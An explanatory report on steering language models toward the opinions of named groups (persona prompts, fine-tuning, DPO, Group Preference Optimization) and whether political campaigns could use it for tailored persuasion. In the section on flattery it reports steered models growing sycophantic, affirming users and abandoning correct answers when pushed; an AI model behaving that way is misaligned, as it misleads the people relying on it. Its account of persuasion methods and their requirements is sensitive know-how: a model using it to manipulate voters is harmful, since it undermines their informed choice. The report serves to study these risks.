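# Group Preference Steering and Targeted Political Persuasion

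## What is group preference steering, and why might it matter for political campaigns?

Group preference steering is any method that makes a language model's output match the opinions or preferences of a named group of people, such as Nigerians or Americans over 65. Researchers developed it so that chatbots would serve people whose views the models otherwise represent badly. A political campaign could use the same methods to work out how a group of voters thinks and to write messages that suit that group.

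*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes a system that predicted what share of American Hindus would choose each answer to a survey question about concern over climate change. The system received 15 samples of how Hindus had answered other survey questions, but not the group's name or any description of it. Because it had already learned from other groups' answers, it could use these samples to move its prediction toward the answer Hindus actually favour. Ordinary language models did not make the right shift when told which group to imitate. In another test, on Nigeria, fewer than ten samples were enough to improve the match between predicted and actual answers.

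Fifteen samples is not much. Pollsters have already published far more than that on most of the groups a campaign would care about.

### Why a campaign might want this

Finding out what voters think is slow. According to *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), a focus group typically brings together six to ten people for an hour and a half to two hours, and a party needs several groups for each kind of voter it wants to understand. Simulated groups take a fraction of the time and money. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes their appeal to campaigns, which can question hundreds or thousands of artificial voters of different ages, regions and religions without talking to a real one.

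Campaigns have also begun using chatbots to text voters. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* covered Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia whose team used them even though he is "personally pretty against AI". These chatbots use campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Nothing in the CBS account suggests that anyone had steered them toward particular groups, but a campaign might want to try.

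The older name for this goal is microtargeting, which means using data about people to choose the political message each narrow group or person receives. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) traces microtargeting's notoriety to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that scraped data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. According to *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018), the firm advertised "up to 5,000 data points on over 230 million American voters" and tried to infer personality traits to predict which message would persuade whom.

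Whether microtargeting works is a separate question from whether it is bad. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that it can bring politics to people who ignore the news, for example by showing a 20-year-old a party's position on university funding. But it also lets a party pose as a single-issue party to several audiences, with a different issue for each.

Microtargeting can involve both deciding who gets a message and tailoring it, which means writing or choosing the content to suit the recipient. A farmers' party that advertises only in rural areas is targeting its message, but it may not be tailoring it if everyone gets the same leaflet. Group steering is mostly relevant to tailoring.

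### Models, prompts and training

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which a model might rate "home" as likely and "bananas" as unlikely. After "Can you eat", "bananas" would be the more likely of the two. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Formally, the model is a probability distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ are the tokens so far, called the context.

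The simplest way to steer a model is with a prompt, which is text that a user puts into that context. Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories from the details of real survey respondents, including race, age, ideology and party, and gave them to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They then had the model complete a sentence about how each person had voted. Across three presidential elections, the model's answer matched the real respondent's in 85 to 89% of cases. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a person's party predicts much of their voting. For people with no party leaning, the agreement in 2020 was 53%, barely better than a coin flip, and these may well be the voters a campaign most wants to understand.

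Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections and shape its behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a chosen set of examples. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that prompting works on almost any model, while fine-tuning requires computing power and access to the weights. A campaign could get that access by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

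Fine-tuning often uses preference data, which record which of two replies someone prefers. Researchers can build such data for a group from an opinion poll. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), a reply that expresses the group's most common answer counts as "chosen", and one that expresses a different answer counts as "rejected". This method is convenient but ignores the size of the majority, so on a yes-or-no question, a group that splits 51 to 49 produces the same pair as a group that splits 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by having their system predict what share of the group supports each option.

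A reward model is a second model that scores the first model's candidate replies. A developer can train the first model toward high scores or pick the highest-scoring reply from a batch. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model to predict how far each reply would move a person's belief (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). At each turn of a conversation, their system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

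That reward model was trained on records of people changing their minds. If it had been trained on a group's survey answers, it would have scored how well a reply fits what the group already thinks. A high score for persuasion does not guarantee a high score for fit, or vice versa. For example, a message can match a group's opinions perfectly without changing anyone's mind.

### Where steering could enter a campaign

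Targeted persuasion takes four steps. A campaign has to learn about a group, write something for it, reach it and change its mind. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) divided covert propaganda into four different steps: somebody builds a model, the propagandist gets access to it, the propagandist distributes the output, and the audience comes to believe it. They started from the model because they wanted to find the points where developers, platforms or governments could intervene. Starting from the campaign's work makes it easier to see what steering would add.

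Group preference steering would help campaigns most in learning what voters think, because it predicts a group's opinions from a few of its answers. Simulation is also cheap; one study by Argyle and colleagues, a simulated survey of how Americans describe the two parties, cost $29 to run on GPT-3. But simulated answers can be wrong. Novelli and colleagues list known failures of simulated focus groups, including sycophancy (the artificial voters agree too readily) and the disappearance of minority views. They would let parties use simulation to sort through draft messages, with real people checking anything important, but not to replace a live discussion meant to find out how voters reason with one another.

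A steered model might also help write messages, either by drafting one in terms that a group finds natural or by scoring several drafts and picking the one the group would probably like best. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to help propagandists who lack linguistic or cultural knowledge of their target, and steering is a more deliberate way of supplying that knowledge. There is less evidence for this use. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on multiple-choice questions and sketched how it might extend to longer text, but did not test that extension.

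Steering does almost nothing to help a campaign reach people. A campaign that knows what Hindus think about climate change still has to buy advertising space or find phone numbers, and people then have to read the message. Chatbots do make conversations cheaper once they have begun, but that saving comes from automation, and an unsteered chatbot would provide it just as well.

Steering can help change minds only indirectly, by improving the message. Researchers can measure whether the message is better.

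### How researchers measure persuasion

People who click on a political advertisement already differ from people who scroll past it, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the advertisement's effect. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning the message at random. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had 76,977 participants, British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model and then rated it again. The model argued for a set position with the treatment group, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so the difference between their average ratings afterwards is the persuasive effect.

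In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), control participants also chatted with a model, but about something non-political. This accounts for any effect that a few minutes with a chatbot might have on people's answers, whatever the topic.

Researchers usually report the effect in percentage points. If the treatment group averages 58 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily mean that 8% of people switched sides, since everyone may have moved a little. Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models given only a basic instruction to persuade moved people by 8.34 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. The difference is about 2 points, but reporting it as a 27% increase makes it sound much more alarming.

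Any such figure is an estimate, because a different set of participants would have produced a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, persuasion rose by 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The gain is probably real but small, since the whole interval is above zero and below one point.

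That number is close to the one that matters most for steering, the tailoring gain, which is the persuasive effect of a tailored message minus that of the best generic message on the same issue. Tailoring gains are hard to measure precisely. If people's ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points and each version of a message goes to 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval around the difference extends 1.96 × 25 × √(2/1000), or about 2.2 points, in each direction. That is too wide to distinguish a gain of half a point from zero. Asking for people's opinions beforehand narrows the interval, but a small study that finds no significant gain from tailoring may still have been too small to detect one.

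A cheaper way to test messages is to ask people how persuasive they find them, but these ratings don't measure how much the messages change people's views. The message with the higher average rating can therefore be the less persuasive one. Suppose there are two messages, each with two readers. The first message gets ratings of 8 and 6 out of 10 and moves its readers by 3 points and 1 point. The second gets ratings of 7 and 5 and moves its readers by 4 points and 2 points. For both messages, the reader who gave the higher rating also moved further, but the first message has the higher average rating (7 versus 6) and the smaller average effect (2 points versus 3).

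Summerfield and colleagues reported in 2024 that people rated model-written messages as more persuasive when the messages suited their personality, but that none of the three studies that had measured attitudes directly found a significant difference between targeted and untargeted versions.

A measured change in attitude does not guarantee a vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. A campaign that chose messages by how far they moved survey answers could therefore choose the wrong ones for getting people to act.

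### What steering is for, and the worry about misuse

One argument for steering is that language models, by default, reflect some groups' views better than others'. Santurkar, Durmus, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 American demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models poorly reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people, among others, and prompting a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the problem. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* still describes many of them as collapsing toward an average human preference. People whose views are far from that average have good reason to want a model that can be steered.

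The people who developed this ability recognized early that it could be misused. Argyle and colleagues warned in 2022 that models which imitate groups this well could help someone target those groups for misinformation, manipulation or fraud. A year later, Zhao and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that more tailored responses might help convince members of a group to do unethical things, and that their method would align a model to harmful preferences as readily as to harmless ones. Both warnings are general, with no estimate of how much damage misuse could do, and the second does not mention elections. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

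The warnings do not establish whether steering materially lowers the cost of tailored influence. Steering could make research and writing cheaper, or make messages persuasive enough that the same budget moves more people. But cheaper research and writing would save little if campaigns spend most of their money on reaching voters, and tailoring may add almost nothing to a message's persuasiveness. If the risk is serious, it is also unclear what would help, because a blunt restriction would affect the older, widowed and otherwise badly represented people whom steering was meant to serve.

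## How is a language model steered toward a group?

The easiest way to steer a model is to tell it which group to imitate. Other methods show the model some of the group's answers, retrain it on them, or add a smaller model that predicts what the group would prefer. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most work, except that Group Preference Optimization (GPO) takes a lot of work once and then very little for each new group.

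Researchers call the goal steerable pluralism, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) defines as adapting faithfully to a stated perspective or group. A model steered toward bakers, for example, should answer the way bakers do. Steerable pluralism differs from Overton pluralism, in which a model lays out every view that people hold, and from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population does. In practice the goals overlap, because many steering methods try to reproduce the full spread of answers within one named group. If 55% of bakers preferred to exercise in the morning, 25% in the afternoon and 20% in the evening, such a method would try to match those percentages.

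Most tests of steering use opinion polls. OpinionQA contains about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, along with the answers of different demographic groups. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) gives the example of a question about government help for people in need, where a model steered toward liberals should choose "Should provide more assistance". GlobalOpinionQA groups answers by country and takes its questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey.

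There are two common ways to measure opinion match. One is to count how often the model's top answer is also the group's most common answer. The other compares the whole spread of answers and gives a score from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, in order, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the predicted share would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the real shares. If a model predicts that every baker exercises in the morning, 25% has to move one step (to the afternoon) and 20% has to move two (to the evening). So W is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65, and the score is 1 − 0.65/2 = 0.675. A model that assigns a third of the bakers to each time of day scores 0.825 without using any information about them, so a score above 0.8 isn't necessarily impressive. It also scores higher than the first model, which gets the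 most common answer right.

### A persona in the prompt

A persona prompt names or describes the group. To steer a model toward people in the northeastern United States, Zhao and colleagues tried a survey question about where the person lives, with "Northeast" as the answer. They also tried a first-person description and an instruction to the model to answer as if it lived there.

The choice between these ways of naming the group can determine whether a model predicts the group's answers better or worse than guessing. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers for 22 American groups, so lower numbers are better. Guessing, by spreading the prediction evenly over all the answers, gave 0.178. Comparing real respondents with a random resample of themselves gave 0.031, which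 is about as well as any method could do. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, got 0.138 with the survey-question style and 0.209, worse than guessing, with the "answer as if" style.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* found an even weaker effect in four small open-weight models. On questions that divided the groups, a one-line persona describing the user raised the rate at which the models picked the most common answer in the user's group from 29.1% to 30.2%. The models were not asked to play that person, so this is a weak test of imitation.

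Newer models do better. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models to give a percentage for each answer to 144 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 0.835 for China with no steering and 0.895 when the prompt asked it to pretend to be from there. For Germany, its score rose from 0.883 to 0.913. Asking in the country's main language also helped in more than 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompt. This method can't distinguish between groups that share a language, such as American Democrats and Republicans.

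Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model from 2025, picked an American group's most common answer 66.3% of the time when they named the group and asked the model to reason step by step. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, did so 53.5% of the time with the same approach. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are both far from the newest models now, so these figures are better read as a lower bound on what a campaign could get from a prompt today.

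### Example answers in the prompt

A prompt can also include some of the group's real answers. For example, a prompt about bakers might include the fact that 60% like to get up before seven on a day off, followed by a question about when they prefer to exercise. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. The model's weights stay the same, and the examples affect its answers only while they are in the context.

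Giving examples often didn't help with older models. When Zhao and colleagues gave models 15 or 20 examples without naming the group, the answers matched the group less well than the models' ordinary answers did. They suspected that the models had rarely seen text in that format. Suh and colleagues supplied five examples as well as the group's name, and Llama-3-70B's distance was 0.166, worse than with the best persona prompt alone.

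Liu and colleagues' results are more encouraging, though uneven. Adding five examples to a persona raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, from 0.828 to 0.878 for China. GPT-5's score barely changed for China (0.895 to 0.900) and fell for Germany (0.913 to 0.898). This may be because the examples added little to what GPT-5 had already learned about two large, heavily studied countries. Examples may help more for groups the model has learned little about, but these tests don't show whether they do.

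*COLD-Steer* (2026) describes a method between prompting and retraining. It uses examples to adjust a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, without changing its weights. With ten examples per group, the method could bring Llama-2-7B's answers closer to those of OpinionQA groups. Unlike prompting, it requires access to the model's internals.

### Retraining the model for one group

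Fine-tuning makes the group's opinions part of the model, so nobody has to mention the group in the prompt. Retraining every weight takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Someone who wants to imitate five groups can train five adapters and swap them in and out of the same model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. For each question q and response r, it tries to reduce

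−log p(r | q)

where p(r | q) is the probability that the model gives to that response. The quantity gets smaller as the response becomes more likely. Zhao and colleagues drew the example responses in proportion to their popularity, so for bakers, about 55 in every 100 examples on the exercise question would say "morning". A model that learns these examples well learns the spread of opinion and not just the favorite.

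*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* used Pew polls to steer a language model toward the opinions of particular groups. Another language model rewrote each poll question as something a person might casually ask an assistant and wrote short replies arguing for each possible answer, so group members didn't have to write any. A filter removed replies that hedged or refused, and the poll results determined which of the remaining replies counted as the group's own. This produced between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs of replies for each group, from between 450 and 939 questions. The political groups left out people who leaned toward neither party, so there was no adapter for them.

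Training data can also come from online forums. *OpinionGPT*, an earlier project that *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reused, has eleven adapters trained on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman, where members of a group answer other people's questions. Someone who wants a model that talks like one of those groups can use an existing adapter instead of training one.

SFT only shows the model what to say. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also shows it what not to say, with pairs of chosen and rejected replies. For bakers, the chosen reply might recommend a morning run and the rejected one an evening run. DPO gives each reply y to a question x an implicit score:

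s(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

π is the model during training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the method holds the model to that copy. A reply's score is positive if training has made it more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Training then reduces −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

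At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so both scores are zero and σ of their difference is 0.5. Suppose training then makes the morning reply twice as likely and the evening reply half as likely. With β = 0.1, the difference in scores is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.14, and σ rises to about 0.53. Training on thousands of such pairs pushes the model toward the group's side of each question.

Given the same data, DPO beat SFT in 83% of the comparisons in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. On questions that divided the groups, SFT raised the rate of picking the group's own top answer from 29.1% to 37.7%, and DPO raised it to 40.6%. SFT also made the models slightly more likely to pick a different group's top answer, while DPO made them slightly less likely to. So DPO was better at teaching what is distinctive about a group. Even with DPO, the models got most of these questions wrong after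 training on thousands of examples. All four models had fewer than ten billion weights, and bigger models might do better.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that DPO tends to drift toward the majority view within a divided group, and proposed a version that first learns how common each belief is and then matches replies to beliefs. A more practical drawback of both DPO and SFT is that every new group needs its own training run. This is fine for a handful of groups, but Zhao and colleagues found per-person training impractical when they wanted to adapt a model to more than a thousand people.

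### Group Preference Optimization

GPO avoids this problem by learning how groups differ in general. It trains a small separate module on many groups at once, and the module then adapts to a new group from a few of that group's answers, with no further training. The language model's weights never change.

The language model first turns each question and possible answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Zhao and colleagues fed in the question and answer together and averaged the embeddings of all the tokens. They then paired each averaged embedding with a score, the share of the group that had chosen that answer.

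The module itself is a transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use. To train it, Zhao and colleagues repeated the following steps many times:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Split the group's data at random into context, for which the module sees the scores, and targets, for which it doesn't.
3. Have the module predict the missing scores.
4. Adjust the module's weights so that the real scores become more likely.

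In symbols, training makes this quantity as large as possible:

L(θ) = E [ Σ log p(yᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₘ ; θ) ], summed from i = m + 1 to n

- xᵢ is the embedding of a question together with one of its answers.
- yᵢ is the share of the group that chose that answer.
- n is the number of question-and-answer pairs for the group. The first m are the context and the rest are the targets.
- θ stands for the module's weights.
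- p is the probability that the module gives to the real score yᵢ, based on the context.
- E is the average over random choices of the group and of m.

Varying m trains the module to handle both small and large samples. The formula adds up the log probabilities of the targets because the module predicts each one separately. Zhao and colleagues tried letting the predictions depend on one another and saw no noticeable improvement.

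To illustrate what the module learns, suppose its training groups include gardeners and musicians but not bakers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Up before 7 | Up from 7 to 9 | Up after 9 | Exercise: morning | Exercise: afternoon | Exercise: evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardeners | 70% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Musicians | 20% | 30% | 50% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
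| Bakers | 60% | 22% | 18% | ? | ? | ? |

The bakers' answers about getting up are the context, so m is 3. The three unknown shares are the targets, so n is 6. The bakers' answers about getting up are four-fifths of the way from the musicians' to the gardeners'. If the same is true of exercise, then 51% of bakers prefer the morning, 26% the afternoon and 23% the evening. The real figures were 55%, 25% and 20%, so this prediction scores 0.965, compared with 0.825 for a guess of one-third each.

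A real module learns a more flexible rule than a straight line between two groups. It learns this rule from hundreds of questions, and it can use the embeddings to determine which context answers are relevant to which targets. The same principle still applies. If groups that agree on some questions tend to agree on others, a few of a group's answers provide a lot of information about the rest.

A normal transformer keeps track of the order of its inputs. Zhao and colleagues removed that feature because the order of a group's survey answers is meaningless. They also stopped the targets from influencing one another. Together, the two changes raised the score from 0.782 to 0.820 in the tests with 60% of the groups in training.

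The researchers also tried giving the module the group's identity, but this made it perform worse. In one comparison, the score fell from 0.946 to 0.926. The researchers attribute this to the module's lack of general knowledge about the world, which a language model has. For example, the module can use the information that someone is an early riser, but not that they are a baker.

So far, the module only predicts survey answers. To steer what a chatbot writes, a developer could use the module as a reward model, either to pick the best of several drafts (best-of-n sampling) or to train the chatbot further. After that training, the chatbot would no longer need the module. Zhao and colleagues did not test either use.

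### What GPO's tests found

The tests, from 2023, used models that are now very old. For the United States, Zhao and colleagues took 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA and 22 groups defined by traits such as region, income, religion and party. They trained the module on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. For the international test, they used 2,554 questions and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. Each new group supplied 15 context examples with Alpaca-7B and 20 with Llama2-13B.

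GPO beat the next-best method by 7.1% on the American groups and by 8.4% on the countries. The next-best method on the American groups was in-context fine-tuning, which also learns from many groups but retrains the language model itself. Zhao and colleagues report that it took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO in the country tests. A reward model trained separately for each group did worse than SFT, perhaps because 15 or 20 examples are too few to train one.

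Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals. They picked 100 people from each of 15 polls, gave the module 12 of each person's answers and had it predict another 18. It was more accurate than the other methods across the 15 topics. This may be the paper's most relevant result for microtargeting, since it suggests that a short questionnaire could replace a separate training run for every person.

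But these tests used only multiple-choice opinion questions. The module was not tested on speeches, leaflets or text messages, and nobody measured whether its choices would persuade anyone.

### What has followed

By October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani had reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, and GPO was one of many training methods they covered. Some of the newer methods make a special module seem less necessary.

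Suh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups. They used one model for all the groups and named the group in the prompt. Training compared the predicted share of a group choosing each answer with the real share, so the model learned the spread of opinion within the group. For Llama-3-70B, the distance between predicted and real answers fell by about a third, from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after fine-tuning.

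The same approach worked for groups missing from the training data. The data included no age groups, for example, but fine-tuning Llama-2-7B still closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and the best achievable result for age groups, about the same as for groups in the data. The fine-tuned model needs only a description of a new group, whereas GPO needs some of the group's answers. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72 to 78% of the improvement.

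Zhang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning. The model reasoned in writing before answering and received a reward of one point if it picked the group's most common answer and none otherwise. Llama 3 8B trained this way reached 72.3% on OpinionQA, compared with 67.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 66.3% for the much larger GPT-4.1 with only a prompt. Training therefore still helped in 2025, but the retrained small model led the well-prompted large one by only six points.

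Long-form writing has received less attention. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that nobody had validated GPO-style methods on open-ended tasks. Their method adapts to one person from a few of that person's choices between pairs of replies. They trained it on more than a million synthetic preferences, which language models had generated for imaginary people. It beat an unpersonalised model 82.6% of the time. A version with GPO's training objective won 62.8% of the time, which was no better than putting the person's choices in the prompt (63.2%).

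A language model judged those contests. Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 real people, who preferred the personalised reply to the ordinary one about 68% of the time. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that few-shot steering improves writing, but it is weak evidence about political persuasion. The questions covered harmless topics such as travel, because the researchers deliberately left out topics that involve people's values, and the participants said which reply they liked, not whether it had changed their minds.

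Other researchers have built on GPO's module more directly. *PluralLLM* (2025) trains it across several groups without pooling their raw data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining several groups' preferences when training a single model, with the aim of treating all the groups fairly, which is nearly the opposite of what a campaign would want. According to *APPA* (2026), neither GPO nor its multi-group successor had put the module into a full loop of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot to give replies people prefer.

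Giving a model a group's name can change its answers without bringing them closer to the group's real answers. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the distance between the model's answers and the group's before and after steering. If the distance hasn't shrunk, the model may only be reproducing a stereotype.

### What each method requires

| Method | Data about a new group | Access to the model | Computing | Skill |
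|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Its name or a description | Any chatbot | None beyond normal use | Writing and checking a prompt |
| Example answers in the prompt | A few poll results | Any chatbot | Slightly longer prompts | Finding relevant polls |
| SFT for each group | Poll results on hundreds of questions, with replies that another model can write | Weights | One GPU for up to three hours per group | Some machine-learning programming |
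| DPO for each group | The same, plus rejected replies | Weights | The same | The same |
| GPO | 15 to 20 answers, after training on many other groups | Embeddings | One GPU to train the module, then no retraining | Adapting research code |
| One fine-tuned model for all groups | A description, after training on many other groups | Weights | One larger training run | Adapting research code |

The three-hour limit comes from *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. Experimenting takes far more computing than the final run. Zhang and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours on an A100, a powerful GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI training).

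None of these requirements would stop a determined campaign. It could start from an open-weight model and use the code that Zhao and colleagues or Suh and colleagues have published. A campaign with no programmers can still write a persona prompt, and more difficult methods might add little for a large, well-known group.

A lack of survey data could be the main limit on steering toward small groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* used a question only if more than 30 members of the group had answered it, since the most common answer among a few people could easily be a fluke. A poll of 1,000 people would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. GPO needs few answers from a new group, but each answer is a percentage, and calculating it requires surveying enough members. Published polls are therefore most useful for steering toward broad groups, such as women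 or Republicans. For a group as narrow as undecided dairy farmers in one county, a campaign would probably have to run its own survey first.

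## Does a model that answers like a group know what would persuade it?

A steered model predicts how members of a group would answer a survey question when nobody has tried to persuade them. A campaign wants to know how a message would change their answers, and even a model that matched the group's current opinions perfectly might not predict that. So far, steered models are also far from matching those opinions perfectly.

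### How well does steering imitate a group?

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, from August 2026, steered four small open-weight models toward 13 American groups: two by party, two by gender, and three each by education, income and marital status. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) did better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or a persona prompt, but on questions where the groups disagreed, it raised the rate at which models picked their group's top answer only from 29% to 41%.

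These are averages, and steering worked much better for some groups than for others. The table shows how often the models picked the group's most common answer before and after DPO, averaged over the four models. It covers all the test questions, including ones where the groups agreed.

| Group | Before | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
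| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

Both groups in each pair had the same number of training examples on the same questions. The differences between education levels and between income levels were too small to distinguish from chance. The study trained each adapter only once, so a second run might give somewhat different numbers, but the party and gender differences appeared in all four models.

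One possible reason for the party difference is that chatbots already lean toward left-wing American opinions, so training one toward Republicans has to work against that lean. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, any campaign targeting Republicans would face the same handicap, including a Democratic one.

Steering was best at distinguishing Democrats from Republicans, the difference that campaigns least need a model to understand. A model trained on one party's answers picked that party's top answer 27 percentage points more often than a model trained on the other party's answers did. For marital status, the equivalent gap was only 7 points.

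### Flattery and giving in

Steering might make a model more sycophantic, because it trains the model on what a particular audience likes to hear. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tested this by asking the steered models questions that were unrelated to opinion polls and did not name any group.

One test used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged the author to be in the wrong in all 200. A language model rated how warmly each model's reply affirmed the author, from 1 to 5. After DPO, the models steered toward Democrats averaged 2.9 and those steered toward Republicans averaged 2.7. Compared with the unsteered models, warmth fell in all four Republican versions and rose in three of the four Democratic ones.

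The difference is small, and some of it may not be flattery. One writer was a father who had stopped his 14-year-old daughter from joining an astronomy club. A Republican-steered model backed his decision fairly coolly, while a Democratic-steered one called him a concerned and involved parent but questioned the decision. The most similar item in the training data was a poll question about encouraging girls, on which the two parties' most common answers differed. So the models may have carried a political opinion over into family advice. A campaign would want some carry-over, since it needs the model to write messages rather than answer surveys, but it would have little control over where else the opinions appeared.

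Other tests used questions with right and wrong answers. When a user hinted at a wrong answer to a trivia question, accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 percentage points with a persona prompt, 5.1 after DPO and 7.6 after SFT. When the user replied "Are you sure?", DPO models steered toward Democrats switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one on 10% of the questions, and those steered toward Republicans did so on 13%. A campaign chatbot with this weakness might agree with a voter who is wrong about the candidate's policies.

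SFT also reduced hedging by more than a point on a five-point scale in the models for all 13 groups, probably because it copied the style of training replies that had been filtered to reduce hedging. DPO used the same replies but barely changed hedging.

### Stereotypes and missing variety

A model that imitates a group well should reproduce the disagreement among its members. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey, asking each version of a small Microsoft model every question 500 times. The unsteered model already gave less varied answers than real people. Persona prompts reduced the variety further, sometimes to a single stereotypical reply. The OpinionGPT adapters, trained on Reddit posts, often produced more disagreement than the real group had.

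For both liberals and conservatives, every version's answers varied too little. This is a serious flaw for a campaign, because persuasive messages are aimed at waverers, and there are no waverers in the simulation if every simulated conservative gives the same answer.

The same study also measured which opinions go together by calculating, for each pair of questions, whether groups with higher average answers to one also had higher average answers to the other. It then correlated the pattern in the models' answers with the pattern in the real answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Two random halves of the real respondents scored 0.999. Persona prompts scored 0.158 and the adapters scored 0.090, even though the adapters were better at matching the answers to individual questions. A model can therefore get better at predicting what a group thinks about each issue while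 getting worse at predicting which opinions go together.

That model was tiny by current standards. In May 2026, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested models from seven leading companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model 12 political personas and asked it 70 questions. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93% of the variation in their social positions, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. The persona's share is high partly because the researchers chose personas from across the political spectrum, but the choice of model would have accounted for more if some models had not adopted the personas. Under the most radical left-wing persona, the share of neutral answers fell from 38% to 2%.

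However, when a persona made the models more left-wing on economics, they tended to become more socially progressive too, and when it made them more right-wing on economics, they tended to adopt more traditional values. They rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional values, even when the researchers explicitly asked for that combination. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with eight open-weight models from Google and Alibaba in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. A persona that was economically left-wing and socially authoritarian failed to move most of the models in the intended social direction.

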